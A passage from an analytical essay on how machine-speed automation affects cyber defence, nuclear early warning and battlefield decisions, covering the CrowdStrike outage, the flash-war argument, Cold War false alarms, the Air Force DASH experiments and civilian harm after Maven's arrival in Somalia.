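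The Knight case fits Perrow's theory only partly. Several small faults combined in a way nobody expected, but the SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. An ordinary mistake became so expensive because the system traded so fast. The staff could have limited the loss by disconnecting the system from the market, even without understanding the fault, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

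### Cyber defence at machine speed

Computer networks face a problem like Knight's, except that someone causes the fault on purpose. Security software compares what each computer does with known attacks and with normal behaviour. If the activity matches an attack or departs from the normal pattern, the software can block an internet address, stop a program or cut the computer off from the network. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, write that this software often responds within milliseconds, which leaves people on the loop at most.

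There is a strong case for letting software isolate infected computers without waiting for a person to approve it. If malicious software spreads from one machine and the number infected doubles every minute, an analyst who takes 10 minutes to confirm the first alarm will find about 1,000 infected machines. If the software isolates an office laptop by mistake, its owner might lose an hour of work before a technician reconnects it. But isolating a server that a hospital or an air defence unit depends on could do more damage than the attack would have.

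An attacker can also exploit automatic responses. Feldman and colleagues warn that someone who learns how a detection program sorts traffic can flood it with false alarms about harmless activity while making real attacks harder to detect. If the program isolates computers automatically, the attacker might get it to shut down part of the defenders' network.

Security software can also cause a disaster without an attacker. The American company CrowdStrike protects computers with a program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and receives frequent automatic updates about new threats. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Technicians had to repair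 many of them one at a time because a computer that crashed during startup could not reliably download the correction.

Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues recount one of his examples, a Michigan reactor where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. CrowdStrike had to send out updates quickly because attackers move quickly, but that speed also meant the error reached millions of computers before anyone could respond to the first crashes.

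### Fast tactics and slow campaigns

Only part of cyber conflict moves this quickly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examines 48 common claims about cyber conflict, including that it is fast at the tactical level but slower at the operational and strategic levels. Scanning a network or changing permissions takes very little time, but planning a campaign, agreeing on its aims and getting approval take much longer because people and bureaucracies have to do them. Feldman and colleagues mention a Russian-backed group that spent two years inside Yahoo's network and obtained information on 500 million accounts before anyone stopped it.

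Lohn bases his conclusions on reasoning about these claims, not on measurements. He expects AI to do little for steps that are already fast, since large neural networks are slow by computing standards and attackers may have to move slowly to avoid detection. He expects it to speed up slow technical work, such as finding and repairing flaws in software. He expects the higher levels to stay slow as long as people want to keep control, because someone has to find out what the people affected by a decision want. But he thinks organisations may delegate such decisions to AI, even if it isn't ready, because they fear a rival will.

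That pressure is already visible in the repair of software flaws. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers that measures the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the first observed attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. AI tools can now find a flaw and write the repair, but a person usually reviews the repair before anyone installs it, and the article argues that this review now ensures defeat in some situations.

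The argument for skipping review is sound up to a point. Suppose an unrepaired system has a 1 percent chance per hour of being successfully attacked, a review takes four hours, and 2 percent of unreviewed repairs would break the system. Waiting for the review adds about a 4 percent risk of a break-in, while skipping it adds a 2 percent risk of a breakdown. If the two would do about the same harm, the owner should install the repair at once. When attackers needed months to mount an attack, the same four-hour review added almost no risk.

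But the tracker's figures exaggerate the urgency for most owners. They are based on the first attack anywhere in the world, and any particular network may have days or weeks before someone attacks it. The figures also don't show how much of the change is due to AI. And the simple comparison of risks assumes that breakdowns happen independently. If a supplier sends a faulty patch to a million computers, they may all fail together, as happened with CrowdStrike's update, and there would be too few technicians to fix them all at once. An organisation that patches one isolated server without review takes a much smaller risk than a supplier that patches all its customers' computers that way.

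### The flash war argument

If automated traders can cause a crash that nobody intended, automated weapons might do the same with a war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and again in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

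1. Forces that react faster gain an advantage, so rivals hand more decisions to machines.
2. Neither side can test how its machines will interact with the enemy's.
3. Some of the machines' responses will reinforce one another.
4. The exchange will grow faster than people can understand and stop it.
5. Nobody can halt both sides or undo the damage.

If all five hold, a technical error or a minor clash could become a war that no government chose.

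Armed forces do not always give in to the incentive to go faster. Warships have had automatic defensive modes since at least the 1980s, but Scharre says forces have not used such modes widely in conflict. He also describes strong support among senior US officers for keeping people involved, and expects machines to outpace human control of large battles only over several decades.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Trading firms at least deal with one another in the same market every day, whereas armed forces hide their software from one another and may use some of it for the first time in a crisis.

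Whether the responses reinforce one another depends on what the machines are allowed to do. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles gives the enemy's machines no new targets, and it stops firing when the missiles stop coming. A program that strikes back at launchers, or breaks into the computers an attack came from, can provoke another response. In a market, almost every response is another trade, so feedback starts much more easily.

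### How far the market comparison holds

Physical travel time weakens the fourth premise for most conventional weapons. If two ships fire missiles that take 50 seconds to arrive, as in the earlier Phalanx gun example, a round of attack and reply takes at least 100 seconds. If each round were 1.2 times as large as the last, the exchange would only triple in size in 10 minutes. A signal in optical fibre can travel 10,000 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a second, so a round between computers that far apart could be a thousand times as fast. Lohn notes that even this short delay could start to matter at machine speed.

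Weapons also run out. Knight's faulty software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, while US forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran.

But a flash war would not need many rounds of action and response. If automated defences sank a ship by mistake, the first salvo could kill hundreds of people, and the victims' government might then choose to fight a war that lasted months. Small armed drones that meet at close range could also exchange fire within seconds.

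A flash war could happen even though most wars have far fewer participants than a market. The condition in Johnson's study concerns the number of programs relative to the number of strategies, so a war between two countries could meet it if each sent thousands of drones that all ran the same software. The example of the two network defences also shows that a harmful loop needs only two programs.

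The last premise is the strongest, and here the comparison with markets understates the danger. An exchange can pause trading for everyone and cancel some mistaken trades. War has no such pause, as Scharre points out, and a missile strike can't be reversed. Each side could switch off its own machines, but the first to do so might be defenceless if the other carried on.

The argument is most convincing for cyber operations and close-range drone combat, and least convincing for long-range conventional war, where people usually have at least some minutes to step in. Even in cyberspace, a fast exchange need not by itself lead to a shooting war, since governments would still decide slowly whether to start one. But if the exchange knocked out the sensors a government uses to watch for missiles, officials might mistake the blackout for the start of an attack, and they would have to decide how to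 respond without the information they most needed.

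## Leaders deciding in minutes during a crisis

When a missile warning arrives, officers have to interpret the sensor data, aides have to find the head of government, and ministers or allies may want a say before anyone acts. Even if each person thinks quickly, the group can be slow, because people have to reach one another, explain what they know and settle disagreements. Adding people usually makes the consultation longer, whereas an overloaded targeting cell can add reviewers to share the work.

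### From a warning to an order

| Step | What happens | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see the flames of rocket engines, and radars later pick up the missiles | Little, because sensors already report automatically |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real | Potentially minutes, less the time needed to check the software's answer |
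| Briefing | Aides reach the leader and explain the situation | Some, since software can draft the summary, but the leader still has to understand it |
| Consultation | The leader questions advisers and talks to ministers and allies | Very little beyond faster translation and preparation |
| Order | The leader chooses a response, and crews verify and carry it out | Little, because much of the transmission is already automatic |

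Machines have done much of the work of warning of nuclear attack and transmitting launch orders for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mentions early-warning systems that alert operators automatically and rockets that can transmit launch codes to missile silos.

Consultation is hard to speed up, but a US president can skip it because ordering a nuclear launch doesn't require anyone else's agreement. If the earlier steps take too long, the president can save time by consulting fewer people.

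Leaders face a milder form of this pressure in ordinary crises. Antony Blinken, a former US deputy national security adviser who later became secretary of state, recalled several attacks that people immediately called terrorism but that turned out to be something else. In RAND's *Can Humans Survive a Faster Future?* (2018), he called speed the biggest change in almost 25 years of government work and expected it to make bad decisions more likely.

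### How long missiles take to arrive

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path could arrive in about 10 minutes. A Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about 7 minutes, and an Indian Pralay would hit Islamabad in less than 6 minutes. NTI thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did.

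Leaders have only part of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, who wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The next table shows how most of a 30-minute flight could be used up. The six minutes for assessment come from a false alarm in 1979, and the other times are invented.

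| Step | Minutes | Minutes with faster assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 1 |
| Briefing | 5 | 5 |
| Order and launch | 10 | 10 |
| Left for consultation | 7 | 12 |

If a president and six advisers shared the 7 minutes for consultation equally, each could speak for one minute. Faster assessment would give each of them nearly two. But it wouldn't help if the missile arrived in 7 or 10 minutes, because the steps other than assessment and consultation take 17 minutes. AI therefore adds the most discussion time for leaders who already have some. Governments with the least time need a way to respond after the missile lands.

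Cruise missiles can leave even less time. India fired them at Pakistan for the first time during four days of fighting in May 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. In NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister says Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess an incoming BrahMos missile. The adviser had reason to stress the danger, and Pakistan's leaders did not have to decide whether to retaliate in that time. They could still consult after the missile landed, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire.

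Some weapons also make an attack harder to assess. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives the example of Pakistan's Ababeel missile, which carries several warheads that follow different paths. Indian defenders would have to track them all during a flight of five to ten minutes.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. A simulated attack had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the warning to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

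The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the radars were working normally but had detected no missiles, and that the satellites had detected no launches. A conference of senior officers declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so they never called the higher-level conference that would have included the president.

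The officers could resolve their doubts quickly because the sensor data reached them separately from the faulty display. Low tensions also made them sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Still, if submarine missiles had really been 10 minutes away at the first alarm, only about 4 minutes would have remained.

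A month earlier, a warning system had reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, got the call at about 4 a.m. The alarm was false, but it made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

Even a real launch can take minutes to interpret. On March 14, 1980, the US detected two Soviet missiles launched from the Kurile Islands, one of which might hit an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the White House joined the conference within a minute. The conference ended five minutes after it began, once officers had established that both missiles would land on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. If they had to wait for the missiles'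 paths to become clear, faster software could not have shortened the delay much.

Three more false warnings followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon traced them to one component, where a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in messages that should have reported no missiles. The first lasted six seconds. The second lasted about 30 minutes, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers then changed the program to recognise the error, but the new code did not immediately identify a similar one three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

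One of these alarms almost reached the president. In Gates's account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again and said that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, places the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

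Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system had worked, because people could override the computer's mistake. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same alarm could have ended more dangerously during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Forden reports that missile crews received a preliminary attack warning that morning, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Both statements may be true, since crews can receive a warning without being ordered to prepare for launch.

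### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack and because no radar or telescope had confirmed the launches.

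Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disputes the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. Podvig says Soviet leaders would have wanted several confirmations and would not have fired until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

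If Podvig is right, Petrov's doubts made the alarm easier to dismiss, but Soviet procedure provided the time that mattered most. Petrov's reasoning also depended on the small number of missiles. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches instead of five. Podvig's account of the procedure makes that seem less likely, though it is hard to know how leaders would have behaved under such pressure.

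### Time saved and time spent checking

Amoroso and colleagues call the shortage of time in nuclear warning inherent, unlike the induced shortage they describe in Gaza. They doubt that faster assessment by AI will give leaders more time, as its supporters hope, because someone still has to check the result.

They give several reasons why the check could take a long time. Good results in testing don't show whether a particular alarm is correct. The software may make a mistake that a person would easily avoid, or it may be unable to show why it reached its conclusion. In the earlier 30-minute example, AI saves 5 minutes of assessment. The president gains one minute if officers need 4 minutes to check its answer, but loses one if they need 6.

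As with Patriot in 2003, even a very accurate system needs a check when real attacks are rare. If it gives one false alarm every 20 years and a real surprise attack happens once every 1,000 years, about 98 percent of its alarms will be false.

Checking the system's result may use up the time it saves, depending on how the system presents its evidence. In 1979, officers found contradictions within a minute because they could look at the satellites and radars directly. Software might speed up the check by showing such contradictions on the screen, or could slow it down by merging everything into a single probability. Officers could also check the result while aides were finding the president. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements, so they show only that the gain is uncertain.

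The United States also imposed part of the nuclear deadline on itself. A missile's flight time is fixed, but a president has to decide before it lands only if the plan is to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Odom argued against that option in 1979. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that an attack on the missiles was under way, and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

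### When warning outruns understanding

Most crises develop over days, but a series of quick decisions can make them worse. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, Dennis Phua argues that AI can shorten the time to a warning much more than it shortens the time people need to understand it. He is concerned with the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula.

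His example is China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Sensors could show where the ships and aircraft were, but not whether China was sending a political message, trying to intimidate Taiwan or preparing for war.

Leaders need less certainty to take a precaution than to decide what an opponent intends. A government that sees unusual activity may send more surveillance aircraft, which the opponent could interpret as a search for targets. If the opponent then moves its missiles, the first government has to interpret a new warning that its own precaution helped cause. This can happen even if every step is reasonable and the sensors are accurate throughout.

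Consulting allies is slow and can also escalate a crisis. If the United States, Japan and South Korea discuss a warning about North Korea, they may correct one another's mistakes. But Phua points out that the talks can convince an opponent that a coalition is forming against it. Governments may therefore have to choose between acting without their allies' knowledge and consulting them, which could make the crisis look more serious.

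In November 1979, the US responded to a false alarm by sending up at least 10 fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later complained to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defense official would not rule it out.

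Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later choices. Waking the defence minister is private and easy to reverse, while a public promise to defend an ally is hard to take back. He does not always recommend delay, because waiting can also be dangerous. His argument is plausible but conceptual. He acknowledges that the 2024 exercises were not an AI crisis and that the Cold War alarms do not show what AI will do.

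### War games with fast machines

RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game in which the United States and its allies Japan and South Korea faced a China that dominated the region, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

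They had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting killed people, and Wong recalls, "It was a different game after that." She says the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

The full study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. A player might give up time to think in order to send that signal, and the opponent might see only a faster threat. The study predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. RAND describes the work as exploratory.

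A single war game can reveal a possibility its designers overlooked, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. The designers had to decide how imaginary future weapons would behave, and those choices may have shaped the result. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times, sometimes with fast machines and sometimes with slow ones, and compare how often it escalated.

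Later games have covered related problems. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with responses simulated by language models. This tests whether models decide as people do, not how people decide when a machine leaves them little time. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between uncrewed vehicles. Its expert players concluded, according to Breaking Defense, that the US and its allies should adopt new safety rules for their drones even if China rejects or breaks them.

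Public experiments that vary the time available to ministers or senior commanders are hard to find. Researchers could give experienced officials the same ambiguous warning with 5, 15 or 60 minutes to respond, and record whom they consulted and what they decided. Without that evidence, the claim that machine speed makes leaders escalate rests mainly on reasoning and a few games. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies typically contribute to failures of deterrence but are not the main cause, and that the risk is greatest where several technologies together worsen familiar sources of conflict.

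### Whether leaders can take more time

A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack does not have to launch on a warning. Missile submarines hidden at sea could retaliate hours later, after leaders knew whether any warheads had exploded. This is the strongest reply to the fear that AI will rush leaders into nuclear war, because it removes the need to decide within minutes.

The reply is weaker for a country with few weapons or poor communications. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier kinds of automation. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders, and reportedly built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. Accounts differ, but in one version the system checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the military leadership, then waited between 15 minutes and an hour. After that,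 a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Such a system could let leaders wait, since retaliation would not depend on their survival, but a fault in it might be catastrophic.

Better sensors can also give leaders more time. According to the National Security Archive, American radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning of a missile attack, while the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. Sensors can also show leaders that no attack is coming. In 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American submarine missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden thinks Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields.

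AI might give leaders hours more to decide if it could recognise preparations for a launch. But such signs are usually ambiguous, because crews may move missiles for an exercise, protection or an attack. Leaders would have more time to consult but, as Phua fears, also more warnings to interpret.

A leader can also refuse to hurry. Brzezinski waited for confirmation even though he believed the president had only minutes to decide. After a terrorist attack on April 22, 2025, India waited 15 days before striking Pakistan. Leaders who start an operation can often choose their pace, but those who have to respond to it have less choice. Waiting is safer when a country's forces can survive a first strike, and easier when the leader has told ministers and allies beforehand which actions a warning alone would not justify.

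### Human control of nuclear launch

The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Amoroso and colleagues. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed this in a non-binding political statement. Nuclear states have not ruled out AI that identifies launches, detects preparations for them or helps to select a response. A leader could therefore make the final decision while relying on software for both the warning and the options. The 2024 statement sets no minimum time for the leader to question either.

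## The argument for taking people out of fast decisions

Even someone who wants a person to decide on nuclear launch may doubt that a person should approve every shot in a fast conventional battle. Keith Dear, who heads an AI centre at the technology company Fujitsu, expects AI to supervise AI in such battles, with people involved only beforehand. He calls keeping someone in the loop at that speed "a choice to lose" in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. Hill and Gerras, the US Army War College professors, have developed this view in the most detail.

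### How approval could make results worse

Pentagon leaders expect people working with AI to outperform either alone. As Hill and Gerras break down the reasoning, people and machines each have useful abilities the other lacks, so together they have more abilities than either has alone and will therefore do better. Hill and Gerras question whether having more abilities makes the team do better. A team can have every ability it needs and still act too late because one member has to wait for the other.

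Their own argument runs roughly like this:

1. In intense warfare, more sensors, masses of autonomous machines and networked operations will demand faster and more complex decisions.
2. People who must approve those decisions will fall behind, and each late approval will make the next decision more out of date.
3. To catch up, officers will improvise in ways that leave only a show of control.
4. The resulting harm to the mission will outweigh whatever human control still adds.

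A truck moving at 15 metres a second can travel 2.7 kilometres while three officers in turn each take a minute to approve an attack on it.

Hill and Gerras apply this only to high-intensity war and accept that humans working with AI will probably do well in some other settings. They also write that they take no pleasure in the conclusion. In the last essay of their series (Hill and Gerras, 2024), they treat the rise of "empowered military AI" as inevitable and call for arms control to limit its dangers.

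A careful officer may make better decisions than the software when there is time, and worse ones when decisions pile up. Taking the officer out could therefore help even if the officer has good judgment, but only if the software alone decides at least as well as the hurried officer would.

### Whether the faster side wins

Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, told the conference where Dear spoke that an enemy who decides faster will probably gain the momentum, even with imperfect decisions. For example, suppose two missile crews can each destroy the other with one hit. The faster crew fires first and hits half the time. If it misses, the slower crew takes a careful shot that hits 90 percent of the time. The faster crew wins 50 percent of these duels and the slower crew wins 45 percent. Speed is the better choice as long as the hurried shot hits more than about 47 percent of the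 time.

The result depends on the assumptions that the first hit ends the fight and that a miss does no harm. If the hurried shot might hit a friendly jet, as in the Gettysburg shootdown, the faster crew can win most of its duels and still do its own side more harm than good.

In a broader claim from the US Air Force, Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that US forces must decide faster than any adversary. The article describes an experiment from May 2026. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that early results showed significantly faster decisions. Those results measure how quickly a staff decides, which is only one of the things that determine who wins.

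The Air Force divides making an executable plan into 13 steps. The best-known experiment in the series tested one of them, which took people about 19 minutes and software less than a minute. If all 13 steps took people 19 minutes each, the whole plan would take just over four hours, and using software for that one step would save about 7 percent of the time. But if software later did 12 of the steps in a minute each and a person still took 19 minutes over the last, that last step would take up about 60 percent of the total time. The bottleneck Hill and Gerras describe therefore gets worse as automation spreads, even if it hardly matters today.

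Other delays would remain, such as the aircraft maintenance and crew rest that seem to have limited the pace in Iran. A drone can show within minutes that a launcher is burning, but finding out whether the enemy can still fire missiles from that area may take days. Governments would also still need time to decide what they want from a war.

Johnson uses this last point to argue for human judgment. Small tactical decisions can have large political effects, so the more of them armed forces hand to AI, the more they need people at every level of command who understand those effects. Software cannot settle which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when a state should make peace instead of escalating. Data from past wars are sparse, and an enemy tries to change the rules that the data reflect. Johnson also cites Boyd, who thought that the fast rhythm of small units had to fit within the slower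 rhythm of higher command, or the force would lose coherence.

Johnson makes some of the same predictions as Hill and Gerras, including that hurried junior officers will change the software's settings without permission, but takes this as a warning against pursuing speed. Johnson thinks forces can often decide faster without AI if senior commanders state their aims and trust junior officers to act on them. Live data from AI may undermine that trust by tempting generals to direct small units from far away.

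Johnson's argument is conceptual, but its claim about political effects doesn't depend on how capable the software is. But the argument mainly supports human control over aims and limits, which commanders can set hours ahead, and doesn't show that an officer has to approve each shot. A captain who allows automatic fire at incoming missiles for the next hour has made a political and tactical judgment at a human pace.

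### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best public comparison of people and software at this kind of work comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of three experiments held in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers spent about two weeks alongside battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The table gives the main results of the second and third experiments.

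| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a target that someone has already identified | Plan a course of action for a mixed problem, such as protecting a drifting ship |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for software | About 8 seconds | Less than a minute |
| Quality of people's answers | About the same as the software's | 48% viable |
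| Quality of the software's answers | About the same as people's | 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, built tools to help them, and then compared crews that had the tools with crews that did not. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem, so a tool that passes on every solution creates the bottleneck that Hill and Gerras describe.

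Some of the options were also bad. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the programme, told The War Zone that the software had, for example, proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He blamed this partly on the short development time and expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. For one tool, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent, so one flaw caused at least two thirds of its errors. A person who notices such a flaw can prevent hundreds of bad recommendations, which is an argument for checking a sample carefully even when nobody can check every recommendation.

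*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports a much clearer win for the software in DASH 3. But the 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people's plans in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several cautions from Colonel Ohlund. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it beforehand so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for real operations.

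These conditions make DASH 3 a poor measure of what experienced planners can do, but a better test of Hill and Gerras's argument, which concerns people who face unfamiliar problems under pressure. DASH 3 is some evidence that software can plan better, as well as faster, than such people.

Neither experiment tested whether a person should approve the result. To test that, the Air Force would have to compare the software's choices before and after an officer approved or changed them, and vary how long the officer had. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point, which suggests that people could still improve them. The DASH 2 task began with targets already identified, so its results do not show whether software would detect that a supposed naval building was a school.

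Later experiments may strengthen the case for people working with AI. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes an exercise in which a Space Force officer led a crew of Air Force battle managers. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force's research laboratory, said that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental capacity. If so, software that speeds up decisions may also relieve some of the overload that Hill and Gerras expect.

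### Civilian deaths after Maven's arrival in Somalia

Experiments with invented targets can't show how AI affects people near real ones. For Airwars, which records alleged US strikes and the civilian harm reported from them, Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the military introduced Maven's early computer vision there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

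| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, corresponds to the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 or so deaths correspond to the higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

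Maven may not have caused either increase. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement that commanders be nearly certain no civilians would be harmed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the White House would not confirm this. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Since the rules seem to have changed nine months before Maven arrived, a monthly count of harm could help separate the effects of the two. If harm began to rise in March, the looser rules would be the more likely cause.

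Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi thinks it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Palantir replied that Maven's technology helps deter wars and protect civilians when wars happen.

The early software was also much weaker than today's. Katrina Manson reports in her book on the project that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the Pentagon first trained the models on drone footage from there.

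A case from Syria shows why better detection alone may not protect civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two people and blew off the arm of their friend Barakat, who said all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim that they were civilians. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander was wrong about who was in it.

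The Somalia figures therefore don't support the claim that early military AI made strikes safer for civilians, although they can't show that it made strikes more dangerous. They also can't show what happens when people are taken out of decisions, because Maven only supported decisions that officers made.

### When human approval helps

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how much harm the delay does. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewers caught 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Suppose they also reject 38 of the 950 sound ones, and some of the attacks they rightly approve come too late. The shares in the table are invented.

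| Target | Sound attacks approved too late | Sound attacks lost in all | Lost for each mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | None | 38 | About 1 |
| Mobile launcher | 10% | 129 | About 3 |
| Incoming missile | 60% | 585 | About 15 |

The reviewer's check is worthwhile if one wrong attack does more harm than losing the number of sound attacks in the last column. It is almost certainly worthwhile when the target is a bridge, because a wrong attack may kill a family, and a commander can reconsider a rejected target the next day. When the targets are incoming missiles, the ship might be lost long before the reviewer prevents a single mistake.

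If a reviewer catches only 20 of the 50 mistakes and everything else stays the same, the delay per mistake caught doubles. A reviewer who approves everything catches none, so the delay has no benefit. Hill and Gerras have this last case in mind, but reviewers can end up approving everything for two very different reasons.

Approval can be useless in principle or only because the reviewer has too much work. The test is whether the reviewer could improve the decision with only one case to review and all the time the event allows. If not, approval is useless in principle. This is roughly true of a ship's gun firing at a missile that is seconds away. It would also be true if the software had all the reviewer's information and judged it better, so that the reviewer's changes mostly made things worse. If the reviewer could improve the decision, the workload is the only problem, and commanders can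 make approval useful again by adding reviewers or accepting fewer recommendations.

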